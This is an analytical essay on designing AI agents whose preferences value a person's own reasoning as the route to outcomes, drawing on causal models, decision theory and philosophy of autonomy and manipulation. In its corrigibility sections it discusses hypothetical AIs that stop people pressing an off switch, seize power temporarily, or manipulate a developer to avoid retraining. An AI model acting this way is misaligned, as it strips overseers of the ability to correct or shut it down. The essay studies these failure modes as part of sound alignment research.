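# Valuing the causal route to outcomes as a basis for respecting human autonomy

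## What it means to care how an outcome comes about

A person is autonomous when she governs her choices by wants and reasoning that are her own, though theories differ on what makes them her own. Respect for autonomy is important in medicine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) notes that proposed conditions for informed consent often require that nobody manipulated the patient into giving it. A surgeon who frightens a patient into an operation spoils her consent even if the operation is the right one. Artificial intelligence researchers face a related problem when they decide what a machine that talks to people should aim at. One proposal is to write respect for autonomy as a preference about causes. An agent with this preference cares both what a person chooses and which chain of causes led her to choose it.

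Suppose a shopper wants either red shoes or blue shoes, each with probability 1/2. The shop is confusing and its lamps distort colours, so without help she goes home with the colour she wanted only six times in ten. An assistant can stay silent. It can give her balanced facts about both pairs, or only true facts that favour blue. It can press her toward blue by nagging her and making her feel foolish for hesitating. Or it can predict which colour she wants (assume for now that it is always right) and press her toward that colour. The numbers in this example are invented for illustration.

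| Message | P(buys blue) if she wants blue | P(buys blue) if she wants red | P(gets what she wants) | P(buys blue) overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Balanced facts | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| One-sided true facts for blue | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.675 | 0.775 |
| Pressure toward blue | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Pressure toward the colour she is predicted to want | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

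The last two columns are calculated from the two before them. If a is the chance that she buys blue when she wants blue, and b is the chance that she buys blue when she wants red, then she gets what she wants with probability ½a + ½(1 − b) and buys blue with probability ½(a + b). For the one-sided facts, these are ½(0.95) + ½(0.40) = 0.675 and ½(0.95 + 0.60) = 0.775.

A shop with too many blue shoes would choose pressure toward blue. An assistant that cares only about the shopper's results would choose pressure toward her predicted want, which scores 0.95 against 0.90 for balanced facts. This second standard is familiar. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe and criticise the view that an AI system serves a person well when it acts to satisfy her preferences as far as it can. On that view, pressure toward her predicted want is the best message.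 Many people would object to that pressure even though it doesn't tilt sales toward one colour, since half of all shoppers still buy blue.

Prediction error can't fully explain the objection, which still applies when the assistant predicts perfectly, as the table assumes. But real assistants mispredict, and pressure toward the wrong colour makes the shopper likely to choose it. If the assistant predicts correctly with probability q, she gets what she wants with probability 0.95q + 0.05(1 − q), or 0.05 + 0.90q. That falls below the 0.90 she gets with balanced facts once q drops below about 94 per cent. So doubt about the other party's accuracy explains much of the ordinary suspicion about pressure "for your own good", without any special concern for autonomy.

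A defender of preference satisfaction could also reply that the shopper prefers not to be nagged, so a full account of her preferences would rate the last message lower. This may well be true, but it concedes the main point, because this preference is about how she came to buy the shoes. It also protects her only as long as she keeps that preference, and a clever enough assistant might talk her out of it.

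### Drawing the routes

We need some terms from the study of causation to say exactly what is wrong with the last message. A *variable* is anything that can take different values. We can describe this example with four: the shopper's want, the assistant's message, her reasoning about the shoes, and her choice. A *causal model* is a set of variables with a rule for how each depends on the others. A *causal graph* leaves out the details of the rules and shows only arrows from each variable to those that depend on it directly.

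In the shoe graph, arrows run from want to reasoning, from message to reasoning, and from reasoning to choice. Facts in the message affect her choice through her reasoning, by changing what she believes about the shoes. Another arrow runs directly from message to choice, and pressure affects her choice this way. A *route* is a chain of causes by which an action leads to an outcome, so the assistant has two routes to her purchase, one through her reasoning and one that bypasses it.

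The direct arrow calls for some caution because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains, one variable is a direct cause of another only relative to the variables in the model. Pressure presumably works through shame or fatigue, and adding a variable for shame turns the single arrow into a chain. The graph therefore depends on what the modeller has already decided to count as the shopper's reasoning.

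An *intervention* sets a variable to a value from outside, overriding whatever normally determines it and leaving the rules for every other variable unchanged. The encyclopedia's example is a gas grill whose flame depends on the gas level and the igniter. If someone pours in kerosene and lights it with a match, the flame no longer depends on the gas. How the meat cooks still depends on the flame, and the gas level doesn't change. On the graph, the intervention removes the arrows pointing into the flame and keeps those pointing out of it.

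The first four rows of the table are interventions on the message. The fifth is a rule for choosing between pressure toward blue and pressure toward red based on what the shopper wants, so it adds an arrow from want to message. Under this rule, wants and purchases match 95 per cent of the time, and to an inspector who has only a record of the two, the assistant looks like a superb adviser. The record can't show what happens when the assistant presses blue on someone who wants red, because the assistant never does so. The inspector can find out by intervening to make the assistant press blue whatever the shopper wants. The result is the fourth row, 0.95 and 0.95, which shows that her want makes no difference when the message is held fixed.

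Balanced facts, held fixed in the same way, give 0.90 and 0.10. What the shopper wants shapes what she buys in both cases, but with balanced facts this happens through her own reasoning, while under the fifth rule it happens through the assistant's prediction of her.

A *counterfactual* concerns what would have happened on a particular occasion had something been different. Suppose a shopper wanted blue, received balanced facts and bought blue. Would she have bought red had she wanted red and received the same message? The probabilities don't fully settle this, because the answer also depends on background factors that the model leaves out, but they do set limits that hold whatever those factors are. Of 100 such shoppers, 90 would buy blue if they wanted blue, and 10 would still buy blue if they wanted red. So at most 10 of the 90 would have bought blue either way, and at least 80 (89 per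 cent) would have switched to red. If the message instead applied fixed pressure toward blue, 95 would buy blue if they wanted blue, and only 5 would buy red if they wanted red. So at most 5 of the 95 (about 5 per cent) would have switched.

Counterfactuals can also separate the routes by which a single message affects a choice. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use a *nested counterfactual* for this. In their example of a system that recommends posts, they consider how likely a user would be to click on a default post if she held the opinions another post would have given her. The other post then affects clicks only through her opinions. The same method works in the shoe shop if the shopper is given the reasoning she would have had after a certain message, but the message affects her choice in no other way. If pressure leaves her reasoning as silence would have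 left it, she gets what she wants with probability 0.60, the same as under silence, so pressure has no effect by this route. The gain of 0.35 from the fifth rule comes entirely along the direct arrow, while the gain of 0.30 from balanced facts comes entirely through her reasoning. A path-specific objective, which counts only effects along permitted routes, starts from this kind of subtraction.

An *influence diagram* is a causal graph that also marks which variables are an agent's decisions and which are its goals. In the shoe shop, the message is the decision, and the goal might be a sale of blue shoes or a satisfied shopper. In the recommender diagram of Everitt and colleagues, the decision is which posts to show and the goal is clicks. The designers want clicks to come from posts that suit the user's interests. But posts also change the user's opinions, and opinions affect clicks, so a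 system that maximises clicks may get more of them by changing those opinions.

The shoe example has so far kept the shopper's want fixed. If we add an arrow from message to want, so that the message can change what she wants, the assistant could make every shopper want blue shoes and then sell her blue shoes. Whether she "gets what she wants" then depends on whether this means what she wanted when she arrived or when she left. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise the more general worry that once a person's preferences change, it is unclear what serving her preferences means.

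### Manipulation and advice

In this report, an influence on a person's beliefs, wants or choices is *manipulation* if it fails to respect her autonomy, and *advice* if it respects it, as giving her relevant facts and reasons normally does. These definitions don't provide a test for telling the two apart, and there is no agreed one. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or degrades a person's capacity to reason, such as by exploiting her biases or misrepresenting information, and contrasts it with rational persuasion, which appeals to reasons and evidence. This distinction fits the shoe graph well, since the graph has pressure on one arrow and facts on the others.

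Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason is probably too neat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation sorts most accounts into three rough families, which treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and each has trouble with cases that fit the others. Nagging and guilt trips are standard examples of manipulation, yet the target usually notices them and can think about them. A nagged shopper might reason soundly that buying the blue pair is the quickest way to get some peace, in which case the pressure has worked through her reasoning. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) argues that a test of bypassing rationality both misses real manipulation and catches innocent influence, such as a message that triggers the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging things by how easily examples come to mind.

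A rule that forbids only the direct arrow would allow the one-sided facts in the table, because they are all true and work through the shopper's reasoning. Yet a shopper who wants red buys blue with probability 0.60 after hearing them, against 0.10 after balanced facts. The encyclopedia raises the same worry about nutrition labels and advertising, where the choice of which accurate information to present might itself be manipulative. On average, shoppers do better with the one-sided message than with silence (0.675 against 0.60), but all of that benefit goes to those who want blue, while those who want red do worse.

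### The proposal

Under this proposal, an agent respects a person's autonomy when it prefers outcomes reached through her own reasoning to the same outcomes reached by bypassing her reasoning. Two shoppers may both want blue shoes and both leave with them, but the agent still ranks the case where facts led to the choice above the case where pressure did. To choose balanced facts in the shoe shop, the agent must value the route more than the five percentage points of success it gives up.

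*Consequentialism & corrigibility*, a post by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, distinguishes preferences about the state of the world after a course of action ends from preferences that may depend on anything else, including what happens along the way. Caring how an outcome comes about is a preference of the second kind.

Caring how an outcome comes about must rule out manipulation, allow advice and leave the agent useful. Meeting only one of these requirements is easy. An assistant that never speaks manipulates nobody, but in the shoe shop its silence lowers the shopper's success by 30 points compared with giving balanced facts.

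Less crude rules have similar problems. Another post by Byrnes, *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, discusses Max Harms's stopgap of penalising an AI for any change in a person's values compared with what they would have been had the AI done nothing. Harms admits that this discourages harmless conversation, such as talk about the history of philosophy. Byrnes objects that true facts can also change what a person wants. Harms replies that the penalty covers only changes in what the person values for its own sake. The AI may tell her that the shop is closed, which changes her plans, but should not tell her harrowing stories about pigs that change how much she cares about pigs. Byrnes then allows that the objection may have been overstated. On Harms's reading, the rule permits such facts but still blocks any advice that would lead someone to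 care about something new, including advice she would be glad of on reflection.

One could instead let the AI speak freely but make it indifferent to what the person ends up wanting. Byrnes likes much about this idea but rejects it because it would make the AI less useful. To explain something new and counterintuitive, a teacher has to care whether the pupil understands, notice where she is confused and try another approach. In doing so, the teacher is already trying to steer her beliefs, which are hard to separate from her wants. One commenter on the post suggested that the AI could try to make people understand the evidence without pushing for any particular conclusion. In the shoe graph, the assistant would try to influence the shopper's reasoning but not her choice. That sounds right for the balanced facts, though someone still has to decide which facts are balanced. Byrnes guesses that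 manipulation has no definition precise enough to be useful in building such an AI.

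## Choosing what the preference ranges over: end states, histories or causal links

Even without a definition of manipulation, a designer has to decide what the agent's preference compares. An *end-state preference* depends only on how things stand at the end, such as which shoes the shopper owns. A *history preference* depends on the whole sequence of events, including what the assistant told her and how she understood it. A *counterfactual preference* also depends on what would have happened if someone had chosen differently, such as whether she would have gone home with red shoes if she had asked for them. A history includes its end state, so any end-state preference can be expressed as a history preference, and any history preference as a counterfactual one.

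### Why the end state is not enough

Amartya Sen's *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997) describes a guest at a garden party who would like the most comfortable chair. She is delighted if the host leads her to it, but if she may sit anywhere, she would rather not take it herself. She could end up in the same chair either way, and Sen called that end result the *culmination outcome*. The *comprehensive outcome* also includes how the choice came about and who made it. Sen didn't think the guest was irrational, because she is still choosing what she likes best among comprehensive outcomes.

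Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) describes an experience machine that could give you any experiences you liked, such as those of writing a great novel, while you floated in a tank. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in for life, partly because they want to do things and not just feel as if they were doing them.

This refusal is weaker evidence against end-state preferences than it looks, because someone who cared only about the final state of the world could refuse on the grounds that no novel exists when the person in the tank dies. Nozick also imagined a result machine, which would produce in the world whatever results you would have produced. The novel would then exist, so anyone who still objected must care about how it came about. How many people would object is less certain. Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked students to imagine that they were already living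 in an experience machine and could leave. Many chose to stay, which suggests that some of the reluctance to plug in is attachment to the life one has.

### The off switch

In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Byrnes applies the distinction to *corrigible* AI, meaning AI that lets people shut it off or change its goals. He sketches a paperclip-making AI that scores each plan on how well it fits two ideas, "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and "the humans will remain in control", then picks a plan that does well on both. He stresses that remaining in control differs from ultimately winding up in control. An AI could take power from people now and return it much later, and a preference over end states would not penalize this.

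Byrnes originally described the alternative to end-state preferences as preferences over trajectories, or histories. A commenter replied that this was still not enough, because being able to turn off an AI depends on whether it would turn off if someone wanted it to, not on whether the history includes someone turning it off.

Byrnes tried to capture this with a ranking of histories. Best, nobody presses the switch. Next best, someone presses it and the AI turns off. Worst, someone presses it and the AI stays on. The commenter pointed out that an AI with this ranking gains by keeping people from pressing the switch, whether by persuasion or by force. The ranking asks for a coincidence between pressing and turning off, when people presumably want the pressing to cause the turning off. Byrnes answered that one could score each entire history by how corrigible the AI is in it and mark down those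 in which it manipulates people. But he also said that his own proposal would rest on a concept involving causality and counterfactuals, and he renamed his category "any other kind of preference". (The formal conditions for shutdown are a separate matter.)

Another commenter found the proposal much too abstract and asked Byrnes to write "the humans remain in control" in mathematics for some toy environment. An example with two shoe shops is enough to show what the mathematics has to include.

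### Two shops with the same history

A shopper wants blue shoes, asks for them and gets them in each of two shops. The clerk in the first shop gives her whatever she asks for, while the clerk in the second has decided to give her blue shoes whatever she says.

| Clerk | She wants | She asks for | She gets | Had she asked for red, she would have got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obliging | Blue | Blue | Blue | Red |
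| Stubborn | Blue | Blue | Blue | Blue |

The history is the same in both shops, but her request made a difference only in the first. In a causal model, every variable has the same value in both shops, so an end-state or history preference over these variables must rank the shops equally. The shops differ in the rule for what she gets, which is "whatever she asked for" in the first and "blue" in the second.

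A sceptic could correctly object that the histories do differ, because the stubborn clerk made up his mind beforehand, and a model with a variable for his decision would show this. But his decision matters to her only because of the effect it would have had if she had asked for red. A preference over histories can match a counterfactual one if it lists such events, but the list has to be right for every shop.

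Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, make this difficulty precise. They study reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to collect as much *reward* as it can, a number that depends on the current state and the action taken. Their example of an awkward task is "you should always be able to return to the start state", which requires the system to keep the ability to return but not to use it. They call such tasks *modal* because they concern what is possible, and they represent them with a reward that also depends on the environment's *transition function*, the rule for which states follow from which actions.

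They then prove that in any single known environment, some ordinary reward ranks every way of behaving just as the modal reward does. But no single ordinary reward does this across all environments, unless the modal reward was vacuous, meaning that its dependence on the transition function made no real difference. Writing the ordinary reward for one environment would mean listing by hand all the states from which the start is reachable, which defeats the purpose of a system that is supposed to learn about places its designers don't know. Similarly, a reward based on what the shopper asked for and got gives the two clerks the same score, and a designer who patches it for one shop must start again in the next.

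Decision theory also has examples in which people care about what might have been. In *Counterfactual Desirability*, Bradley and Stefánsson (2015) discuss a hospital with one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, who have equal claims to it. Many people would rather toss a coin than give the kidney to either patient outright. If the coin lands heads and Bob gets the kidney, these people think the outcome is better if Ann would have got it on tails than if Bob would have got it either way.

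Standard expected utility theory can't accommodate a preference for the coin toss over giving the good directly to either Ann or Bob. If the only outcomes are "Ann gets it" and "Bob gets it", the toss is worth ½u(Ann) + ½u(Bob), where u is the utility of each outcome. An average can't be higher than both of its numbers, so the toss can't be better than both direct gifts. Bradley and Stefánsson solve this by attaching value to combinations of what happens and what would have happened. Suppose "Bob gets it, but Ann would have on tails" and "Ann gets it, but Bob would have on heads" are each worth 10, while "Bob gets it and would have either way" and the equivalent for Ann are each worth 8. The toss is then worth 10 and a direct gift 8.

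They show that preferences of this kind still maximise something, namely desirability in the theory of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, once that theory is extended to cover counterfactuals. In a related paper, Stefánsson (2016), in *Desirability of conditionals*, argues that the desirability of a counterfactual can't be reduced to the desirability of plain facts. The same method works for the clerks. The obliging clerk's sale could be worth 1 + w and the stubborn clerk's 1, where w is the value of her request having made a difference. (How large w should be is a question for later.)

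Some economists and philosophers find this odd. Bradley and Stefánsson quote John Broome, who asked how something that never happens could affect the value of something that does. Part of the answer is the risk of error, as it was with pressure. The stubborn clerk sends everyone who wants red home with the wrong shoes, which is bad even if we only care about end states. To remove this risk, suppose a clerk predicts every request perfectly, packs the bag beforehand and ignores what the shopper says. Everyone gets the right shoes, so anyone who still thinks something is missing values the causal link itself.

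### Is such a preference coherent?

An agent that values the route will sometimes accept a lower chance of success to take the route it prefers. In the last section's shop example, the agent gave up five percentage points of success to use balanced facts instead of pressure. An observer who looks only at results would see this as waste, and there is a well-known argument that preferences leading to certain kinds of waste are irrational.

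*Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, begins with a professor choosing between three contracts. He prefers a full professorship at $5,000 (A) to an associate professorship at $5,500 (B), because it has more prestige for slightly less money. For the same reason, he prefers B to an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). But he prefers C to A, because it pays much more. A dean who knows this starts him on A and charges him $20 to swap to C, $20 to swap to B and $20 to swap back to A. The professor ends up $60 poorer with the contract he started with, and the dean can repeat the trades.

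A professor who foresaw all the offers would stop partway, so Gustafsson gives a version that works even with foresight. The professor holds A. The dean offers him A with a small fee, then B, then C. Accepting any offer ends the process, and refusing all three leaves him with A for free. At the last offer, he would take C over A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and he would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and A with a fee. If the fee is small enough, he takes A with the fee, even though he could have kept A for free by refusing every offer.

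If an agent's preferences form a cycle, someone can keep taking its money through repeated trades, but caring about the route to an outcome doesn't create a cycle. Suppose an assistant ranks four plans for a shopper, from best to worst: blue chosen on the facts, red chosen on the facts, blue chosen under pressure, red chosen under pressure. Starting from blue under pressure, it would pay a penny to switch to red on the facts and another penny to switch to blue on the facts. Someone who recorded only the colours would see it go from blue to red to blue and lose two pennies. But it won't pay to go back to pressure, so nobody can repeat the trades. An agent that gives every fully described outcome a single number, and always prefers the higher number, can't have a cycle, because the numbers would have to keep rising and yet return to where they started.

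In Byrnes's *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, a restaurant customer keeps paying a cent to swap pineapple pizza for mushroom and then mushroom for pineapple. This is foolish if he cares about which pizza he ends up with, but reasonable if he enjoys making the waiter run back and forth. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* compares such cases to air travel, where you pay the airline and may well end up back at home, but don't mind because you cared about the trip.

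The pizza customer also shows why this defence may be too easy. If we can describe outcomes as richly as we like, the defence works for any agent. Byrnes cites a 2018 post by the AI researcher Rohin Shah, who pointed out that an agent with preferences over whole histories could behave in any way and still satisfy them perfectly. For any behaviour, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 to histories in which the agent behaves that way throughout and 0 to all others, and the behaviour then maximises utility. Even a creature that just twitches, an example AI Impacts mentions, is a perfect utility maximiser under such a function.

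Moral philosophers have a similar debate about *consequentializing*, which means taking a moral rule and constructing a ranking of outcomes on which obeying the rule always produces the best one. James Dreier argued in *Structures of Normative Theories* (1993) that one can do this for practically any moral theory if the ranking can differ between agents. Campbell Brown replied in *Consequentialize This* (2011) that a theory counts as consequentialist only if its ranking is the same for everyone, which excludes some theories. Either way, we learn almost nothing about whether respect for autonomy is a sensible aim by describing it as "maximising something".

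Gustafsson restricts how outcomes can be described by treating two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. The professor objects that "A with a fee, when I could have kept A for free" is a separate outcome that he especially dislikes. Gustafsson argues that rationality requires indifference between that and plain A with a fee, so they count as the same outcome. It is hard to believe that rationality also requires indifference between being informed and being browbeaten. The case of the clerks is less clear, because they differ only in what could have happened. Bradley and Stefánsson think a person may reasonably find it worse to win nothing after passing up a sure prize than to win nothing when no sure prize was available, which seems to conflict with Gustafsson's verdict on the professor. So Gustafsson's principle fairly easily allows preferences about what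 happened along the way, but whether it allows purely counterfactual ones depends on a disputed judgement about which preferences are rational.

I think the more useful safeguard is to fix the preference in advance and see what it rules out.

A utility function fitted to conduct after the fact has no predictive value. If the assistant has a fixed preference for the obliging clerk, we can predict that it will give something up to have the shopper's request obeyed, even when it expects her to ask for blue anyway. Similarly, Skalse and Abate note that if a task only specifies a single desired action for each state, some ordinary reward always makes that behaviour optimal, so the question of what rewards can express becomes trivial. They therefore require a reward to rank all behaviours correctly, including imperfect ones, because training rarely finds the best one.

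### Causal beliefs without causal values

*Subjective Causality* (Halpern and Piermont, 2024) bases a decision theory on causal models, but the theory doesn't automatically value the causal routes to outcomes.

Halpern and Piermont consider someone choosing between interventions, such as a central banker who can set an interest rate. She can also choose conditional interventions of the form "if this is so, do that, otherwise do something else". We can infer from her choices what she thinks causes what. Suppose she is indifferent between setting the rate to 5 per cent and setting the rate to 5 per cent while also forcing unemployment to 4 per cent. Then either she thinks the rate would bring unemployment to 4 per cent by itself, or she doesn't care about the difference. Halpern and Piermont prove that her preferences satisfy five axioms if and only if she acts as if she had a causal model,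 probabilities for the background factors outside it and a utility function, and maximised expected utility.

The utility function applies to a complete list of the variables' values, not to the rules that connect them. The rules serve only to work out which list an action will lead to. The two clerks produce the same list (wants blue, asks for blue, gets blue), so they get the same utility. One of the axioms, which Halpern and Piermont call centeredness, implies that forcing a variable to take the value it already has makes no difference to the agent. If the shopper has asked for blue and is about to get it, the agent must be indifferent between letting her request decide the colour and imposing blue regardless of it.

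A modeller can solve this by adding a variable for whether the clerk ignores requests. The lists then differ, and the utility function can favour the obliging clerk. Similarly, a variable for the assistant's message lets the utility function penalise pressure. But the modeller has to know beforehand which facts give the shopper control and add a variable for each. Alternatively, utility can depend on the rules as well as the values, much as Bradley and Stefánsson let it depend on what would have happened as well as what did.

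### My manipulation or everyone's

A preference against manipulation must also specify whose manipulation counts. Suppose five salespeople are each about to manipulate a shopper. Honest appeals to the store manager have failed, but the assistant could prevent all five cases by guilt-tripping him into closing early. If the assistant wants as little manipulation as possible to occur, it will guilt-trip him, because that means one case instead of five. It will refuse if it wants only to avoid manipulating anyone itself, because guilt-tripping him would be one case of its own manipulation instead of none.

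Nozick drew this distinction for rights. Under a "utilitarianism of rights", you should minimise the total number of violations, while a *side constraint* forbids you to commit one even to prevent more. In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), Samuel Scheffler challenged side constraints by asking why, if manipulation is so bad, it would be wrong to manipulate someone when that reduces the total amount of manipulation. One common reply is that the manager may not be used as a resource for protecting the shoppers, because his claim to decide for himself is just as strong when other people are about to ignore theirs.

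There are also practical reasons to prefer the constraint in a machine. The assistant knows that it would be manipulating the manager, but it only predicts that this would save the five. Without the constraint, anyone who could convince it of such a prediction could get it to manipulate. An agent that minimises total manipulation would also have some reason to keep people from talking to each other, since this would prevent them from guilt-tripping each other. The drawback of the constraint is that five people get pressured, though the assistant can still warn them and care about them in other ways.

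"I do not manipulate" is ambiguous. Suppose the assistant expects its developers to retrain it so that it will manipulate five people next year, and it could prevent this by manipulating one developer today. If it minimises its own manipulation over its lifetime, it will manipulate the developer.

| What the agent wants | One manipulation now prevents five by others | One manipulation now prevents five of its own later |
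|---|---|---|
| As little manipulation as possible by anyone | Manipulates | Manipulates |
| As little manipulation as possible by itself, over time | Refrains | Manipulates |
| Not to manipulate in what it does now | Refrains | Refrains |

Only the last version protects the developers from an assistant that is trying to preserve its own good record. Brown would not call this version consequentialist, because it gives different agents, and the same agent at different times, different aims. It also still needs a rule about helpers, since few people would excuse an assistant for asking another program to guilt-trip the manager instead of sending the message itself.

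## Deciding which kinds of influence respect a person's autonomy

An agent that prefers some causal routes to others has to know which ones respect a person's autonomy. Philosophers have developed theories of autonomy, which explain what makes a person's wants and choices her own, and theories of manipulation, which explain what, if anything, is wrong with a given influence. A designer can turn either kind of theory into a condition on a causal graph by naming the variable or arrow that an influence must leave intact. The translation is rough, partly because some of the theories began as accounts of free will or moral responsibility and were only later applied to autonomy.

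### Wants that a person endorses

Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, from second-order desires, which are about first-order ones. On his account, an addict who takes a drug while wanting to be rid of the craving acts against his own will. An addict who is content with his craving acts freely, even if he couldn't resist it either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) notes that the second-order desire must be a volition, meaning that the person wants the first-order desire to be the one that moves her to act.

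Gerald Dworkin gave a similar account, on which a person is autonomous only if she identifies with her desires and nobody manipulated the reflection that led her to do so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, he later dropped the explicit requirement of identification and required instead that a person be able to ask whether she identifies with a desire.

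On a causal graph, Frankfurt's condition protects the link between what a person endorses and what moves her. It doesn't specify what people should want, so the monk and the gambler can both meet it, and we can often check whether they do by asking them. But the condition may demand too much, since someone who deliberately eats a cake she disapproves of eating has still chosen to eat it. Killmister, in *The Woody Allen Puzzle*, argues that endorsement theories struggle with "authentic alienation", where a person is at odds with a part of herself that is still hers.

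An agent could also use the condition to justify manipulation. In *Humanity Compatible*, Wright (2023) imagines a patient who refuses a treatment because she fears the pain, although she knows she ought to have it. Wright worries that an AI built to satisfy preferences would decide that she "really" wants the treatment and manipulate her into it. An agent that tried to maximise the match between what people endorse and what they do would have the same incentive. Tricking her past her fear would bring her conduct into line with her judgement, and the agent's goal places no limits on how it achieves that match.

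### Implanted endorsement

Cyr's *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility* retells Alfred Mele's story of two philosophers, which is a harder case for Frankfurt. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost all of it. Beth is equally talented but values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has thought through over many years. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. Without telling either of them, he hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann and brainwashers to give Beth the same values and erase the ones that compete. Beth now stays late to review a manuscript, and endorses doing so as fully as Ann would.

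A *structural* account of autonomy considers only a person's psychology when she acts. Ann and Beth now have the same psychology in every relevant respect, so any such account must give them the same verdict, however many structural tests it adds. Critics had already asked what makes a second-order desire a person's own, since requiring a third-order desire to approve it starts a regress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* reports that Frankfurt appealed first to decisive commitment and later to satisfaction, an absence of restlessness or resistance. Satisfaction may stop the regress, but the brainwashers can implant it too.

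In a causal model, the brainwashing is an intervention on Beth's values that cuts the arrows running into them from her years of reflection. It leaves the downstream links intact. Her values still shape what she endorses, and what she endorses still shapes what she does, so experiments on those links would find no fault. But if Beth had reached different conclusions over the years, she would once have had different values, whereas now she would have Ann's anyway. The same would be true of a shopper if an assistant had changed both which colour she wanted and how she felt about wanting it, and a customer satisfaction survey would not reveal this.

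Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, discusses two replies from defenders of structural accounts. Frankfurt appears to accept that there is no difference to explain. David Shoemaker instead suggests that Beth would lack an ability Ann has, because victims of mind control can't critically reflect on their implanted attitudes and change them. Weimer answers that a brainwasher need not remove that ability. The brainwasher could make the new values so central to his victim's identity that she judges the rest of her life by them and seldom questions them. Many people who have never been brainwashed treat their deepest values this way.

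Cyr makes a more worrying argument against requiring a good history. Nobody chooses the character she starts with, yet at some point children become responsible for what they do. If people can be responsible even though their character is entirely a matter of luck, and Beth's new character is relevantly similar, then Beth can be responsible too. Mele's story of Diana, a goddess who designs a person from conception, makes it even harder to distinguish manipulation from ordinary luck. Cyr himself thinks Beth is responsible but less so than Ann, because Beth had less control over becoming the person who acts. He compares this to the way we soften toward a film villain once we learn his backstory.

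A designer can avoid part of this dispute, because whether Beth is responsible for her late nights is a separate question from whether the dean respected her. Even a structuralist can condemn the dean, since Beth endorsed a different life when he set out to change her. But reaching that verdict means comparing Beth before and after and asking what happened in between, which already takes the causal route into account.

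### Whether she would have resisted

Historical accounts treat the way a desire developed as part of autonomy itself. *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele 1993) quotes the conditions of one such account, which John Christman proposed in 1991. On Christman's account, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development when she attended to the process, or would not have resisted had she attended to it. Her lack of resistance must not be due to factors that inhibit self-reflection, and the reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

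This condition protects the causal arrows that run into a person's wants by giving her a hypothetical veto over them. To apply it, we imagine changing only one variable, so that she attends to how the want is forming, and ask whether she would object. Beth would have objected to the brainwashing. Someone who came to love opera because her friends did probably would not have minded, so the condition allows much ordinary influence that involves no argument.

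Whether an influence seems to respect a person's autonomy can depend on whether we ask her before or after it changes her. Christman later changed the test to whether the person would feel alienated from the desire if she now reflected on it in light of its history. Weimer objects that her present psychology determines the answer, which brings back the problem of the twins. Competent brainwashers would make Beth grateful for the brainwashing. Asking the earlier Beth avoids this, but letting her veto changes would also block some that people are later glad of. For example, many teenagers would resist their growing respect for their parents if they noticed it.

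Christman's conditions also rely on the idea of factors that inhibit reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) warns that it is very difficult to separate reasoning that confers autonomy from reasoning that undermines it without appealing to the notion of autonomy itself. In practice, a designer would have to list these factors, such as exhaustion, panic and false deadlines, and defend each one.

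A good history may not be enough to make a desire autonomous either. Weimer discusses another of Mele's characters, Alice, an addiction specialist who decides after careful thought to become addicted to heroin so that she can study the addiction. She later concludes that the experiment is too dangerous, but she can't get rid of the desire, even though she formed it autonomously. Mele therefore proposed that a person autonomously has a desire over some period only if she can shed it during that time or doesn't rationally judge it best to do so. This protects a second causal link, from her present judgement to the desires she keeps. An assistant that helps someone take up a compulsive game should therefore ask whether she could later stop playing, even if she knew the risk when she chose it.

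### Responding to reasons, and to other people

Fischer and Ravizza (2012), in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, begin instead with the process that produces an action, which they call its mechanism. A person has the kind of control that matters for responsibility when the mechanism is her own and responds to reasons. To test whether it responds to reasons, we keep the same kind of mechanism, change the reasons and see whether the action changes. A shopper who is deliberating would put back a pair of shoes if she learned that they leak. If someone had hypnotised her into buying them, she might not, because the hypnosis may have broken the link from her reasons to her choice.

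The encyclopedia entry on personal autonomy points out that a manipulator could alter a person's brain so that each of her endorsements was highly responsive to reasons. The requirement that the mechanism producing her behaviour be her own is meant to exclude such cases. *Guidance control and the anti-akrasia chip* (2018) describes ownership as taking an attitude toward processes of a certain kind, so that one sees oneself as the agent of the behaviour they produce. Fischer and Ravizza add that this attitude must be based in an appropriate way on the person's evidence, so an attitude installed by brainwashers would not count. Their account is therefore partly historical, since it depends on how the attitude arose, and it still needs a standard for which ways are appropriate.

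Ownership may also make a person's standing depend on her philosophical opinions. In *Replies*, Fischer and Ravizza (2000) respond to Mele's case of Phil, who becomes a hard determinist and decides that moral responsibility is a useful myth. Phil still cares about other people and acts accordingly, but perhaps he no longer sees himself in the way ownership requires. Changing his mind about determinism surely shouldn't give an assistant more licence to manipulate him.

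An agent that wants to respect people does better to protect whatever responsiveness a person has than to demand some minimum from her. The entry on personal autonomy argues that Othello may still be the author of his actions even if he is too jealous to weigh the evidence about his wife. Iago wrongs him by exploiting that jealousy, however little responsiveness Othello had to begin with.

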